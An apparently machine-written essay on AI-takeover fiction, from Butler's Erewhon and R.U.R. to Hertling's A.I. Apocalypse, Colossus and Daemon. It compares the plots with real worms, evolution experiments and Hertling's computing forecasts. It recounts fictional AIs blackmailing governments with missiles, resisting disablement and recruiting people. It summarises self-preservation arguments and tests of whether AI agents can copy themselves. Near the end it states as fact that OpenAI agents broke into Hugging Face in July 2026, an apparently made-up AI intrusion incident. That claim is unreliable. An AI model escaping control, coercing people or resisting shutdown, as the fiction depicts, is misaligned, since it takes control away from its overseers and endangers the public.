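# Fiction about AI apocalypse and its influence on how the public imagines advanced AI

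## The machine takeover story and how a story might influence its audience

Fiction about AI apocalypse is science fiction in which intelligent machines overthrow or destroy human society. Its most famous examples are films such as *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999), but novelists and playwrights had worked out most of the plot before anyone built an electronic computer. Researchers, officials and journalists often say that these stories shape what the public expects of real artificial intelligence, and some credit particular films with changing what governments did. These claims are hard to check, partly because people use "influence" to mean several different things.

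An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, hold decisive control over society. A takeover story is a novel, film or other narrative whose plot centers on an AI takeover or an attempt at one. Nobody has to die in it, so a story in which contented people leave every decision to a benevolent machine qualifies. A story about a robot that murders its inventor qualifies only if the robot is also trying to take control of society.

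### From *Erewhon* to the network novels

In *Computers in Fiction* (2000), the literary scholar H. Bruce Franklin finds the fear that machines will evolve until they replace people as early as Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler had already tried out the idea in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863. A later reader's letter to The Press, *Butler and Mesopotamia*, cites Butler's 1901 statement that *Erewhon* began with the 1863 letter.

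Butler asks in the 1863 letter what creature will succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answers that people are building it themselves. His machines gain supremacy without attacking anyone, because more people every day spend their lives tending them, until society cannot do without them. He expects the machines will then treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, since they will still need people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He is at least half joking (he regrets that courtship between steam engines still looks remote), yet he closes with a call to destroy every machine at once. He adds that if readers say this is impossible, they prove that their servitude has already begun.

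In *Erewhon* Butler turned the same argument into a country's history. A traveller reaches a land whose people destroyed their own machinery centuries ago, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them to do it. Its author fears machines for "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", not for what they are in his own day. Because he expects no comparable growth in human powers, he wants people to destroy the advanced machines while they still can, though he admits that these machines are harmless. The treatise led to a civil war that, by the traveller's account, halved the population. The machine-breakers fought with the newest weapons they could invent.

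The Czech writer Karel Čapek centred his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* on an open revolt by the machines. He wrote it in 1920, and it opened in Prague early the next year. Jerz (1999), a web guide with the same title as the play, credits Čapek's brother Josef with the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning drudgery or servitude. The play's Robots are living workers that a factory makes from a chemical substitute for protoplasm, so they are closer to products of genetic engineering than to metal machines.

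Čapek explains in some detail how people lose control. Manufacturers everywhere order Robots because they are cheap and convenient, and governments want more for their armies. Human births stop, and the universities petition for limits on production, but the company's shareholders refuse, and nobody dares to propose stopping production altogether. Meanwhile, one of the company's scientists has made some of the Robots more like people, and these Robots can hate. The Robots seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, then order one another to kill every human being, spare the factories and go back to work. They win, but the heroine has burned the only instructions for making Robots, so they face extinction too, until two of them fall in love and inherit the earth as a new Adam and Eve in the last scene. According to Jerz, Čapek thought critics paid too much attention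 to the device and wrote that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots".

Magazine writers eagerly took up the machine revolt. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* entry notes that artificial brains in the early pulp magazines were prone to going mad and turning on their creators. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), one builds an army of robots 300 feet tall. By 1946 the plot was familiar enough to joke about. Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" is about home computers on a shared network, and in a passage Franklin quotes, its narrator assures readers that Joe is not one of those ambitious robots who decide that the human race is inefficient. A year later Jack Williamson published "With Folded Hands", in which robots ordered to guard people from harm forbid them nearly everything without needing to fight a war.

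The real computers of the 1940s and 1950s filled rooms, and fictional computers grew with them. In the 1960s novelists put whole arsenals under a single central machine, as D. F. Jones did in *Colossus* (1966). The decade's most famous fictional computer, HAL 9000 in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs only a spaceship. It kills most of the crew before the surviving astronaut disconnects it. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky advised Kubrick, according to the online film guide *Evil AI @ The Movies*. Franklin traces HAL's breakdown to a conflict between its logic and a lie that its programmers built in. HAL seizes a ship rather than a society, so *2001* is a borderline case of the machine takeover story.

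Computer networks changed the plot again, because unplugging one computer can't stop a machine that is spread across a network. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), the world's telephone system becomes conscious, and by the time engineers try to shut down its satellites, the satellites no longer respond to their commands. John Brunner wrote about something like a computer virus in *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). The title character of Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) seeks power by planting subordinate versions of itself throughout the planet's telecommunications, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ryan, Thomas J* entry. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) then made intelligent software a staple of the cyberpunk novel.

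### The usual plot, and the machine that researchers worry about

Most takeover stories have the same four stages. People create a capable machine, usually for work or war, and then lose control of it. Open war follows, and the humans eventually recover, though in film the recovery often looks like it was meant to please the audience. Some authors leave out stages. Butler describes no machine revolt, Čapek's humans never recover, and Williamson's robots take over without a battle.

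In the standard takeover story, the machine is hostile because it hates people, resents serving them, or wants to rule. AI safety researchers mostly worry about an indifferent machine, which harms people as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers from a London think tank, draws this contrast in a heading: "The risks of AI arise from indifference, not malevolence". Eden found that nearly all careful accounts of superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task) reject the robot uprising, because it requires human traits such as spite to appear in a machine for no reason. He knew this literature well, having helped to edit a volume of it, but he was also defending it against critics who, in his view, kept attacking film plots instead.

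The argument behind the indifferent machine is that an AI could harm people without any ill will, because they are in the way of its goal. Suppose engineers tell a very capable system to generate as much electricity as possible. It will do better if it controls more land, money and computing power, and very badly if somebody switches it off. People own the land and can reach the switch, so the system has a reason to push them aside. Stephen Hawking compared this to an engineer whose hydroelectric scheme floods an anthill, though the engineer has nothing against ants. Part of the argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who proposed in 2008 that self-preservation may be a basic drive of such systems. Eden cites the proposal but cautions that it rests on several assumptions.

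An indifferent AI could still cause deliberate or sudden harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, wrote in 2025 that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would act to wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations" (quoted in *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025). On MIRI's view, something like the war in the films could happen, though not for the reasons the films give. The motive people expect still affects which dangers they look for. Someone who expects a hostile machine will watch for anger or for the moment it becomes conscious, while someone who expects an indifferent one will worry about a calm, useful system whose goal is slightly off, and will not take politeness as evidence of safety.

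Not all the machines in these stories are hostile. Čapek's Robots hate their makers, but Williamson's carry out a protective order too thoroughly, and HAL's trouble begins with conflicting instructions. Eden praises *2001* and *Ex Machina* (2014) as subtler than the rest. He objects instead to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. The machines in *The Matrix* farm people for electricity, although a human body, by his reckoning, generates about as much as a potato.

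### Three kinds of influence

A takeover story might change what people picture when they hear "artificial intelligence", what they believe is likely to happen, or what governments do. Writers on the subject often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The claim about pictures is the easiest to support. Eden complains that a run of press articles about AI carried Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face. Half a century after the premiere, the Christian Science Monitor's *'2001: A Space Odyssey' turns 50* called HAL "the definitive metaphor for technology's dark side". That is one newspaper's judgement, but it suggests that readers still recognised HAL. However, a person can think of a metal skeleton with red eyes every time AI comes up and still consider a takeover absurd, perhaps because the skeleton makes it look absurd. People who reject the warning can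 even use the association. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that the investor Marc Andreessen, in a 2023 manifesto for faster technological progress, dismisses critics of technology by tying them to old tropes such as Frankenstein and the Terminator.

There are two common accounts of how a story could shift people's beliefs about how likely something is. Cultivation is the hypothesis that long exposure to a medium's recurring themes shifts what people believe about the real world. For example, someone who watches police dramas every evening for twenty years may come to believe that murder is far more common in her town than it is. Priming is a short-lived effect in which a reminder of something changes the answers people give next. A man who has just watched a film about a plane crash may rate flying as dangerous that night, but give his usual answer a month later.

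The difference between priming and cultivation matters when reading any study of audiences. An experimenter can detect priming by showing a film clip to half of a group and asking everyone the same questions straight afterwards, but this doesn't show how long the effect lasts. To look for cultivation, researchers have to compare people who have watched such stories for years with people who have not. But people choose their own entertainment, and those who already distrust machines may seek out films that match their views, in which case their distrust led to the viewing.

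The scholar Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared picture of a technological future that guides institutions and policy. For example, through much of the twentieth century, planners, carmakers and voters in many countries shared a picture of modern life as a house with a garage, and governments built motorways and wrote parking rules to fit it. No single advertisement or film created this picture, and by the time the roads existed, it had become hard to argue with. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany that describes a similar lock-in, in which governments invest on the strength of a promise and then need it to come true because they have invested.

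Calling a dreaded AI takeover a sociotechnical imaginary stretches the term, because Jasanoff's definition, as Oldenburg and Papyshev quote it, concerns visions of *desirable* futures. The stretch is reasonable, since a government can organise itself around a fear as well as a hope. Oldenburg and Papyshev's method also limits what their study can show. They compared three texts, one each from MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR, a research institute that concentrates on the present harms of AI. A close reading of this sort can show what future each text assumes and which policies would follow from it, but not whether any minister read the text or acted on it. Oldenburg and Papyshev state as background that critical scholarship of DAIR's kind has informed laws such as the European AI Act, but their comparison does not test this claim.

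### Four tests for a claim about policy

A claim that a particular story changed a particular policy can be much more definite than a claim about a whole culture, and so it is easier to catch out. Suppose that a mayor orders an inspection of every bridge in the city, and a newspaper reports that a disaster film moved her to do it. The report deserves belief if it passes four tests:

- The decision-maker saw the story.
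- The decision came afterwards.
- The content of the decision matches what the story showed.
- The decision would probably not have come then without the story.

Each test needs different evidence. A diary entry or a witness from the time can establish that the mayor watched the film; an anecdote that its director told twenty years later is much weaker evidence. The timing test requires knowing when the order was drafted as well as when it was issued, because her engineers may have drafted it months before the screening. The match between the film and the order has to be fairly specific. If the bridge in the film falls because its cables have rusted, and the mayor orders inspectors to look at cables, that is some evidence of influence. A general order to improve public safety would be weaker evidence because it would match many films.

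A claim can pass the tests on viewing, timing and content by coincidence. Popular films reach many officials, who make many decisions, and some of those decisions will resemble something an official recently watched. The last test, whether things would have gone differently without the film, therefore matters most. Arguments about it rarely end, because nobody can observe what would have happened. Historians can only look for other causes that were already at work, such as a warning from the engineers, a real collapse in the next town or a budget deadline. Even where they find strong ones, the film may have brought the decision forward by some months or given the mayor a vivid way to explain it. Those effects are real but much smaller than the one the newspaper reported. The people best placed to describe them often have reasons to exaggerate, since film-makers like the credit and politicians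 like to tell a good story about how they made up their minds.

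## The scenario of William Hertling's A.I. Apocalypse

William Hertling, a programmer in Portland, Oregon, self-published the novel *A.I. Apocalypse* in March 2012. He said in a radio interview, transcribed in TheBlaze's *'Singularity' Author Warns That Future AI Could Pose These Threats* (2018), that he could not find a publisher for its series, four novels about the arrival of intelligent machines. The book uses the network plot familiar from Brunner and Ryan, in which a program is too widespread to unplug, but Hertling also wanted readers to take the idea seriously. At about the same time, he posted a forecast, with dates, of when real machines would match the human mind, so both the story and the forecast can be compared with what has happened since.

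### How the Phage takes over

Leon Tsarev is a high-school student in New York who hopes for a scholarship to study biology. His uncle Alexis, in Russia, writes software for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals use for fraud and attacks. Alexis's botnet has shrunk to a fraction of its old size, and the mobsters who employ him threaten to kill him unless he restores it. Leon refuses Alexis's emailed pleas for help until a large man with a Russian accent stops him on the way home from school. According to a 2015 review on the website Fourmilab, Leon then concludes that his own life depends on writing a virus.

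Leon knows far more about biology than about computer viruses, so he imitates bacteria, which can pick up genes from their neighbours as well as inherit them. His virus makes altered copies of itself, looks for useful algorithms on each machine it infects, and adds them to its own code. The variants that defend themselves best and spread fastest crowd out the rest. He names the virus Phage, the common word for a virus that infects bacteria. His uncle loads it onto the 5,000 computers he has left, and Leon, exhausted, goes to sleep.

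When Leon wakes, nearly every networked device in the world is running the Phage and nothing else. Telephones, electronic door locks, vehicles and utilities have stopped working, and New York is starting to burn because the fire trucks can't move. The publisher's description of *A.I. Apocalypse* on Apple Books also lists payment systems and the food supply among the failures, and includes the warning "Billions may die." Leon flees the city with two classmates to look for technology old enough to be immune. Only two kinds of network resist the Phage: military networks behind strict firewalls, and the private network of ELOPe, a secretly intelligent and by now mostly friendly AI that began as a program for improving emails in Hertling's first novel, *Avogadro Corp*.

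Meanwhile the Phage keeps evolving. Its variants achieve more together than alone, so they combine into larger programs, much as single cells once combined into animals. Some of these programs become conscious and explore their world. They form a society, which a reviewer on Goodreads' *A.I. Apocalypse* page says they organise around trade instead of competition. But Warwick, who reviews books on his own site, describes colonies of viruses that make war on each other and eventually on the human race.

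According to the Potomac Institute's *Book Review*, written by a research assistant at the American science policy think tank, ELOPe watches these populations grow and opens communication with them. It becomes the go-between for the two civilisations, and in Warwick's telling it saves humanity in the end. It has to act too fast for people to take part. A listener's comment on an audiobook listing for *A.I. Apocalypse* describes ELOPe starting to fend off a massive attack on itself and the military before the humans in the room have had time to react to the news. Afterwards, the human characters decide to keep encouraging AI and to get better at talking to it.

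The disaster in the book is therefore less final than the title suggests. The book is still a takeover story, since people control almost nothing for a while, but nobody in it sets out to take over. The mobsters want their botnet back and Leon wants to stay alive. The Phage has no goals at first, unlike the indifferent machine that worries AI safety researchers, which has a goal that somebody gave it. Only copies of the Phage that persist and multiply remain, so the virus appears to have a will to survive. It acquires Omohundro's self-preservation drive before it can reason, as bacteria did. This resembles Butler's idea that machines might evolve, except that Butler's machines needed people to breed them.

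### How far a worm can spread

A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, without anyone having to open a file. The Phage is a worm, and two real worms help show which parts of Leon's night could really happen.

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that got into computers through flaws in their mail and user-lookup programs and by guessing passwords. The usual estimate is that it reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, though this number began as a guess. Morris had not written it to do damage. He was worried that administrators would keep the worm out by setting computers to report that they already had it, so he programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up on the same machines until those machines could do little besides run the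 worm.

The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003 was only 376 bytes long. David Moore and colleagues analysed its traffic and found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm had infected about 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Slammer carried no destructive code, but the flood of copies knocked out thousands of cash machines in the United States, delayed flights and left emergency dispatchers near Seattle taking notes on paper.

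Hertling is right that a worm can do great harm through congestion alone, even if neither its author nor its code is malicious, and that an amateur's mistake is a believable cause. The Phage's speed is also believable. If his world contains ten billion networked devices, the Phage has to double about 21 times to reach them all from 5,000, or once every 23 minutes over an eight-hour night. Slammer doubled about 160 times faster than that.

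The Phage spreads implausibly far, because it infects many kinds of device, while a real worm is usually limited to one or a few. Slammer stopped at roughly 75,000 machines because only that many were running a particular Microsoft database program without the latest patch. Morris's worm could run on just two families of computer. A flaw in a phone's software usually can't be used to attack a door lock, a fire truck or a power station, which have different processors and run different programs.

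Hertling's Phage picks up new methods of attack as it goes, so its spread depends entirely on its evolution. Some of the most difficult adaptations would have to come at the start, when it has only 5,000 hijacked computers on which to test variations. If it took a month to evolve a way from office computers into phones, Leon would wake up to a bad but ordinary worm, and defenders would have a month to respond. Network operators were filtering out Slammer within hours. A simple filter would work less well against a virus that keeps changing, so the Phage would have a real advantage over Slammer if it survived that long.

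A virus that stops the utilities also cuts the power to its own hosts. Phones would last a day or so and most home computers would shut off at once, leaving the Phage in laptops with some charge left and in buildings with generators. Perhaps selection would favour strains that leave the power grid alone, but they would need to appear before the power failed. People tend to suggest deliberately turning off the network as a defence. *William Hertling* (Danaylov, 2015) lists a kill switch for the internet among the precautions that the podcaster Nikola Danaylov discussed with the author, though in the novel the Phage has already done most of what such a switch would do.

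### What has evolved inside computers

The best-known demonstration that programs can evolve came from the ecologist Thomas Ray. In 1990 he placed a self-copying program 80 instructions long in Tierra, a simulated computer with limited memory, where random errors crept into the copies. Shorter programs copied themselves faster and multiplied. Parasites about 45 instructions long then appeared, which had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Other programs evolved resistance to the parasites, and some also used the parasites' processing time to copy themselves.

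Ray's Tierra sounds much like Leon's invention, but its programs could survive mutation more easily. A random change to ordinary software nearly always breaks something, so Ray designed a small, forgiving set of instructions that let many changed programs still run. The Phage, however, must mutate in the code that phone makers and car makers actually use. Tierra's parasites also ran a copying routine from closely related programs written in the same language, whereas the Phage finds useful algorithms in unrelated software and adds them to itself. In 2012, that work required a skilled person with plenty of time. Malware writers had been making viruses that rewrite their own code since around 1990, but the rewriting disguised the virus and gave it no new abilities.

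Complicated abilities can evolve from simple ones if the simple ones give an advantage. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues showed this in 2003 with Avida, a system in the same tradition as Tierra. They gave programs extra running time for performing logical operations on numbers, with more for harder operations. The hardest operation needed at least 19 instructions in the right order, and it evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations they rewarded only the hardest operation, and it never evolved.

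This result supports only part of the Phage's evolution. A virus that fights antivirus software and rival strains is rewarded for hiding better or copying faster, but it's much less clear what would reward each small step towards holding a conversation or being curious about the universe. Later Avida experiments lend some support to the idea that cooperating variants could merge into something larger. Heather Goldsby and colleagues reported in 2012 that groups of programs evolved a division of labour when switching between tasks was penalised. Neither Avida nor Tierra has produced anything resembling general intelligence. Tierra's programs mostly became shorter, down to 22 instructions, and eventually stopped evolving anything new.

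Fourmilab praises Hertling for seeing how quickly events would move once billions of machines were thinking far faster than people. But speed helps evolution less than one might expect. If each of ten billion devices made a fresh copy of the Phage every second for ten days, that would come to about 10^16 copies. Earth's microbes produce something like 10^30 new cells in a single year, and they reproduced for some three billion years before animals appeared. The comparison is loose, because the Phage starts as working software and steals more, so it doesn't have to invent everything. It would still have to develop a mind from that software in far fewer tries than life had.

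Hertling had heard this doubt before his novel came out. He posted notes on his blog from an AI ethics panel at OryCon, a science-fiction convention, and they include the remark that AI "isn't simply going to arise on the internet." The panel's other example was IBM, which was building a supercomputer for the purpose.

Since then, a different technology, language models, has made parts of his story easier to believe. Trained on enormous amounts of text and code, these models can often work out what unfamiliar software does, which was the Phage's least believable talent. Institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute have also tested whether AI agents could copy themselves without help, breaking the job into steps such as getting money and computers, obtaining the model's files and installing them somewhere new. The results suggest that leading models can do many of these steps in a controlled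 setting and have been getting better at them, but don't show that the copies could survive on the open internet while people hunt for them. A leading model is also hard to copy secretly because it takes up a great deal of storage, and it needs specialised chips, so it could not run on a door lock.

If a self-copying AI ever escapes, it will probably have been intelligent beforehand, whereas the Phage escapes first and becomes intelligent later. This means that people would have to secure every device on earth to prevent the Phage, but could start by guarding a company's computers to prevent the escape of a model trained there. That can fail too, as when OpenAI agents broke into the firm Hugging Face in July 2026.

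In 2014, a Goodreads reader comparing Hertling's first two novels thought a mind born of the fight between viruses and antivirus software "somewhat more plausible than a glorified spelling correction routine", meaning ELOPe, the AI in the first novel. But ELOPe was the better guess, because today's leading systems descend from programs trained to predict the next word in a text.

There is little evidence about the last steps of the plot, which are the trading, the wars and the rescue. Another Goodreads reader complained that the AIs behave like people because the story needs them to, which seems fair. Hertling's point about speed is still worth taking seriously. In the 2018 interview, he described to the host, Glenn Beck, a battle between AI factions in one of his books. A man's adrenaline starts to flow when the fighting begins, and by the time he is ready to fight, the two sides are already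 negotiating. People can then rely only on what they set up beforehand. Hertling compared this with road safety, which has traffic lights and antilock brakes to prevent a crash, seatbelts and airbags to soften it, and ambulances and courts for afterwards. He said that nothing like that existed for AI and that nobody was thinking about it comprehensively. In *A.I. Apocalypse*, humanity survives because a friendly AI with its own network happens to have been around for ten years.

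### A table that runs to 2052

The forecast that Hertling posted in early 2012 began with a spreadsheet. In 1998 he had listed the processor speed, memory, disk space and internet connection of every computer he had owned over twelve years, and extended the trends into the future. By 2012 he was using those trends to predict when strong AI would arrive, which he defined as general-purpose, self-motivated, independently acting intelligence roughly equal to a human's. He was not worried about weaker AI, arguing that a machine as intelligent as a dog was unlikely to start an uprising because nobody has seen dogs start one.

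He needed to know how much computing a brain is worth, and he took three estimates, measured in instructions per second:

- The low one, 10^14, came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who worked out how much computing it takes to imitate the part of the brain that processes images and scaled the answer up by weight.
- The middle one also began with Kurzweil, who multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 instructions for each to get 10^15. Hertling raised this to 10^16 in his table, openly, to get a more middling date.
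- The high one was his own worst case, a brute-force simulation of every neuron. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and by up to 10^3 firings a second, which makes 10^18.

He also assumed that computing power grows by 47 per cent a year, so after *t* years a computer is 1.47^*t* times as powerful. It becomes a hundred times as powerful when 1.47^*t* = 100, which gives *t* = ln 100 / ln 1.47 = 4.61 / 0.385, or almost exactly 12 years. Successive estimates in his table differ by a factor of a hundred, as do successive numbers of computers, so each step across to a higher estimate for the brain, or down to fewer computers, adds another 12 years.

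| Number of computers | Easy brain (10^14) | Medium brain (10^16) | Hard brain (10^18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | now | 2016 | 2028 |
| 100 | 2016 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 1 | 2028 | 2040 | 2052 |

The dates imply that one computer in 2012 ran about 2 × 10^11 instructions a second, which is about right for a good desktop machine of that year. The "now" in the corner would strictly be 2004. Hertling noticed that if the easy estimate were correct, somebody with 10,000 computers should already have done it, but nobody had.

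The dates are sensitive to the inputs. With Kurzweil's own 10^15 in the middle column, one computer would be enough by 2034 instead of 2040. Hertling mentioned in passing that the brain's glial cells, which may also contribute to thinking, could raise the total to 10^19, which would move the last date to 2058. Yet he wrote that strong AI would be "an absolute certainty" by 2052. The growth rate matters even more. If computing power grew by 25 per cent a year, a hundredfold gain would take almost 21 years, and a brain at the hard estimate wouldn't fit on a single computer until about 2081.

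A larger omission from the table is software. It gives the year in which a machine would be fast enough to run a mind if somebody had already written one. Some of its predictions can now be checked. If each arithmetic operation on a specialised AI chip counts as an instruction, single chips passed 10^14 instructions a second well before 2028, and Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, runs at around 10^15. But an H100 alone doesn't provide a human-level mind. Companies built their capable systems by running thousands of such chips for months to train a model, and a table of speeds doesn't include that total computation.

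Hertling also made a prediction that is easier to check. He wrote that the same spreadsheet gave 2016 as the year when manufacturers would make the last hard drive with magnetic platters, but they still make them. He was right that solid-state storage would become cheap enough for most personal computers. Data centres kept buying magnetic drives because they were cheaper still, and a trend line for solid-state storage alone couldn't show when that demand would end.

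### The hobbyists who did not lead

Hertling made the table to find out when strong AI would come within reach of amateurs. He reckoned that even if the brain was hard to simulate, by 2040 any dedicated person could assemble a hundred computers and start work, the point at which people "really need to be concerned". He thought thousands of hobbyists would probably advance AI far faster than a few small research labs. His evidence was the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's film recommendations, in which the contestants soon overtook Netflix's own algorithm. This was a weak precedent, because the winning team included researchers from AT&T as well as two engineers working in their spare time.

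Hertling was still thinking along these lines in 2014. He calculated that his own computers had shrunk by about 19 per cent a year since 1986, and extended the trend until each was the size of a stick of gum. His living room would then hold 100,000 of them, each 2,000 times as powerful as a computer of 2014. He compared the total to all of Google's computing power and put it at two million 2014 computers, though his own figures multiply to two hundred million. He also left out heat, and even at ten watts each, the computers would draw a megawatt. In a podcast interview from around this time, summarised in *William Hertling* (Danaylov, 2014), he discussed whether superhuman AI was more likely to emerge from a hacker's garage or a military lab.

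A few companies train the most capable models in data centres that cost billions of dollars, and the amateur with a hundred computers has fallen further behind them. Ordinary computers did improve, as Hertling expected, but the companies also spent more, so the price of competing kept rising. His table doesn't account for this because it assumes a fixed target that hobbyists can catch up to.

By the time he spoke to Beck in January 2018, Hertling had changed his mind. Asked whether AI would come out of nowhere, as in his first novel, or from a lab, he said the odds were "strongly biased towards in a lab". The labs had the expertise, and people at Google had millions of times the computing power of someone outside such a company, in effect the computers that everyone else would have in 15 or 20 years. By this reasoning, AI would be unlikely to come from someone like Leon Tsarev.

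Some of the older worry still applies, because people can run a model they didn't train. Several companies release their models for anyone to download, and a hobbyist with good equipment can run and alter the smaller ones at home. A frightened teenager today could not build a new AI in a few days, but he could use someone else's model to work on his uncle's virus.

### What the novels were for, and who read them

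Hertling traced the series to reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* back to back. They convinced him that the largest changes humanity would ever face were coming within his lifetime, and he found very little written about them. He told Beck that most stories in the media were like *Terminator*. He enjoyed those, but he wanted to write "the quiet kind of AI story", in which people gradually realise that something is manipulating them. That description fits *Avogadro Corp* better than its sequel, *A.I. Apocalypse*, in which New York catches fire.

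Hertling also wanted more public discussion of AI. In 2012 he wrote that strong AI was one of the defining issues of the time, along with peak oil, water shortages and climate change. In 2018 he said that refusing to develop AI would only put a country at a disadvantage, so more people needed to understand it and publicly discuss the society they wanted. People who saw only benefits or only risks in AI upset him.

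*The Value of Science Fiction in Understanding the Singularity* (Hertling, 2014) is his fullest defence of using fiction for this. He argued that novels teach people who would resist a lecture and get readers into the habit of asking "what if". He had noticed that the readers who found *Avogadro Corp* far-fetched were new to science fiction, although he had tried to make it as realistic as he could. He also claimed, without offering data, that familiarity reduces hysteria. He thought people were calm about AI because they had grown up with friendly robots, such as Data from *Star Trek*, as well as murderous ones, whereas they had been unprepared for genetically modified food. If he was right, decades of robot stories have made the public harder to frighten, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about them.

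The books found admirers in the technology business. The programme for a 2013 reading of *A.I. Apocalypse* at SXSW, the annual festival in Austin, Texas, named three people who recommended the novel: the venture capitalist Brad Feld; Harper Reed, chief technology officer of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign; and Amber Case. Much of the praise printed on the novel is for its predecessor, *Avogadro Corp*. The retailer's page for EBO Creations' *A.I. Apocalypse* paperback quotes the writer Gene Kim on how email can subvert an organisation, which is the plot of the first book, and Feld's much-repeated "tremendous" was also about that book. Feld said drily of the series that too few people had read it, which was a problem for them "but not for the emergent machines".

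About 4,000 people have rated the novel on Goodreads, and three-quarters of them gave it four or five stars out of five. Common complaints are that the characters talk as if they were quoting Wikipedia, the jargon goes on for pages, and the ending is too tidy. One reader was troubled that Hertling describes a catastrophe far worse than the September 11 attacks "almost clinically". Warwick gave the novel four stars out of five for its ideas but thought it badly needed an editor and a proofreader.

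Warwick also wrote, mistakenly, that neither of the first two novels had been a candidate for a literary award, "and no wonder". The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Prometheus Award Finalists Announced* (2013) lists *A.I. Apocalypse* among twelve nominees for its Best Novel prize, though not among the five finalists. Hertling (2013), in *prometheus award finalists*, confirmed this and said he couldn't begrudge the finalists, since several were favourites of his. *Avogadro Corp* won a science-fiction book of the year award from Foreword Reviews, according to the SXSW programme. The Prometheus Award honours novels that favour liberty, so even a win would have been little evidence of whether the judges found the Phage plausible.

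There is no sign that *A.I. Apocalypse* changed any government's policy or moved public opinion at large, and nobody seems to have named a policy decision that it influenced. The closest evidence is the Potomac Institute's review, in which a research assistant who had read all four novels said they raised issues that might be nearer than they appeared. The review doesn't show that any official acted on those issues. Reed worked for a campaign and liked the novel, but that doesn't show that it affected policy. The novelist Eliot Peper wrote on Goodreads in February 2014 that the book was "apparently" a cult hit at Google, but he gave no source, and he was not a neutral source himself, since Hertling recommended Peper's new novel in his essay the following month.

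Beck probably gave the series its largest audience. He told his listeners that he had found the books over the Christmas holiday and finished the fourth the night before, and he urged anyone interested in the subject to start reading them. He was already immersing himself in the technology and went looking for novels because of it, so his interest in AI came before Hertling's influence. When he described what Americans generally picture when they think about AI, he named the Terminator.

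Readers' comments are the closest thing to evidence about their beliefs. One reader who had studied programming at school wrote that the book made her realise how frightening such a virus would be, then thanked God that it couldn't really happen, "I hope". Another said it made her think about our dependence on technology. These comments come from a few people who chose to read a novel about an AI apocalypse and to write about it, and they worried more about the network collapsing than about the new minds living in it.

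## What four other takeover novels show, and where novels mislead

Hertling's Phage has to evolve a mind before it can want anything, but the machines in four other novels gain power more easily. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a government gives a computer control of its missiles. The program in Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006) threatens companies and hires people, and the AI in Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse* (2011) seizes the world's robots. In Hertling's first novel, *Avogadro Corp* (2011), an email program persuades a company to give it what it needs. These books can teach readers something about AI takeover, but readers go wrong if they treat the plots as forecasts.

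### Missiles, hired hands and robots

Jones, a former Royal Navy officer, set *Colossus* in the 1990s. The United States of North America builds a computer inside the Rocky Mountains, gives it control of the country's nuclear weapons, and deliberately makes the handover irreversible. The government believes an unemotional machine will keep the peace better than politicians if no one can reach it. The designer, Charles Forbin, has doubts, but the President is glad to be rid of the job.

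Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree because the request seems to fit the machines' defensive purpose. The computers begin trading scientific theories faster than anyone can follow, and the two leaders, alarmed, cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to shoot down the incoming one until the link is restored. The leaders give in, but thousands still die. Forbin's colleagues later try to secretly disable the warheads during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, detonates one of the warheads in its silo and destroys Los Angeles as punishment. It assures Forbin that people will learn to love it.

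The least plausible part of this plot is the government's first decision, to give a computer control of its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union probably came closest to doing this in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system meant to allow a nuclear launch after an attack had killed the leadership, but by most accounts Perimeter left the final choice to officers in a bunker. After that first decision, the rest of the plot follows fairly naturally, since Colossus can blackmail people into doing its work and doesn't need a robot army.

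Suarez's Daemon also relies on people. Matthew Sobol, a designer of computer games who is dying of brain cancer, leaves behind a program that starts up when his obituary appears. It kills two programmers who had unknowingly helped to make it, then infiltrates hundreds of companies and uses their money to recruit. Its agents include an identity thief who solves a test hidden in one of Sobol's games, a convict whom it gets out of prison and a television reporter who has just lost her job. It also frames the detective on the case. The American government knows he is innocent but tells the public that the Daemon was his hoax and has him executed, partly to protect the companies whose computers the Daemon could destroy. (The Daemon fakes his death and gives him a job.)

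The Daemon barely counts as an AI, because it has no wishes of its own and only carries out the plan of its dead creator, Sobol. That makes it easier to believe in one way, since Sobol never had to invent a mind. But he had to foresee what investigators, companies and recruits would do after his death, and few real plans of that size keep working once something unexpected happens.

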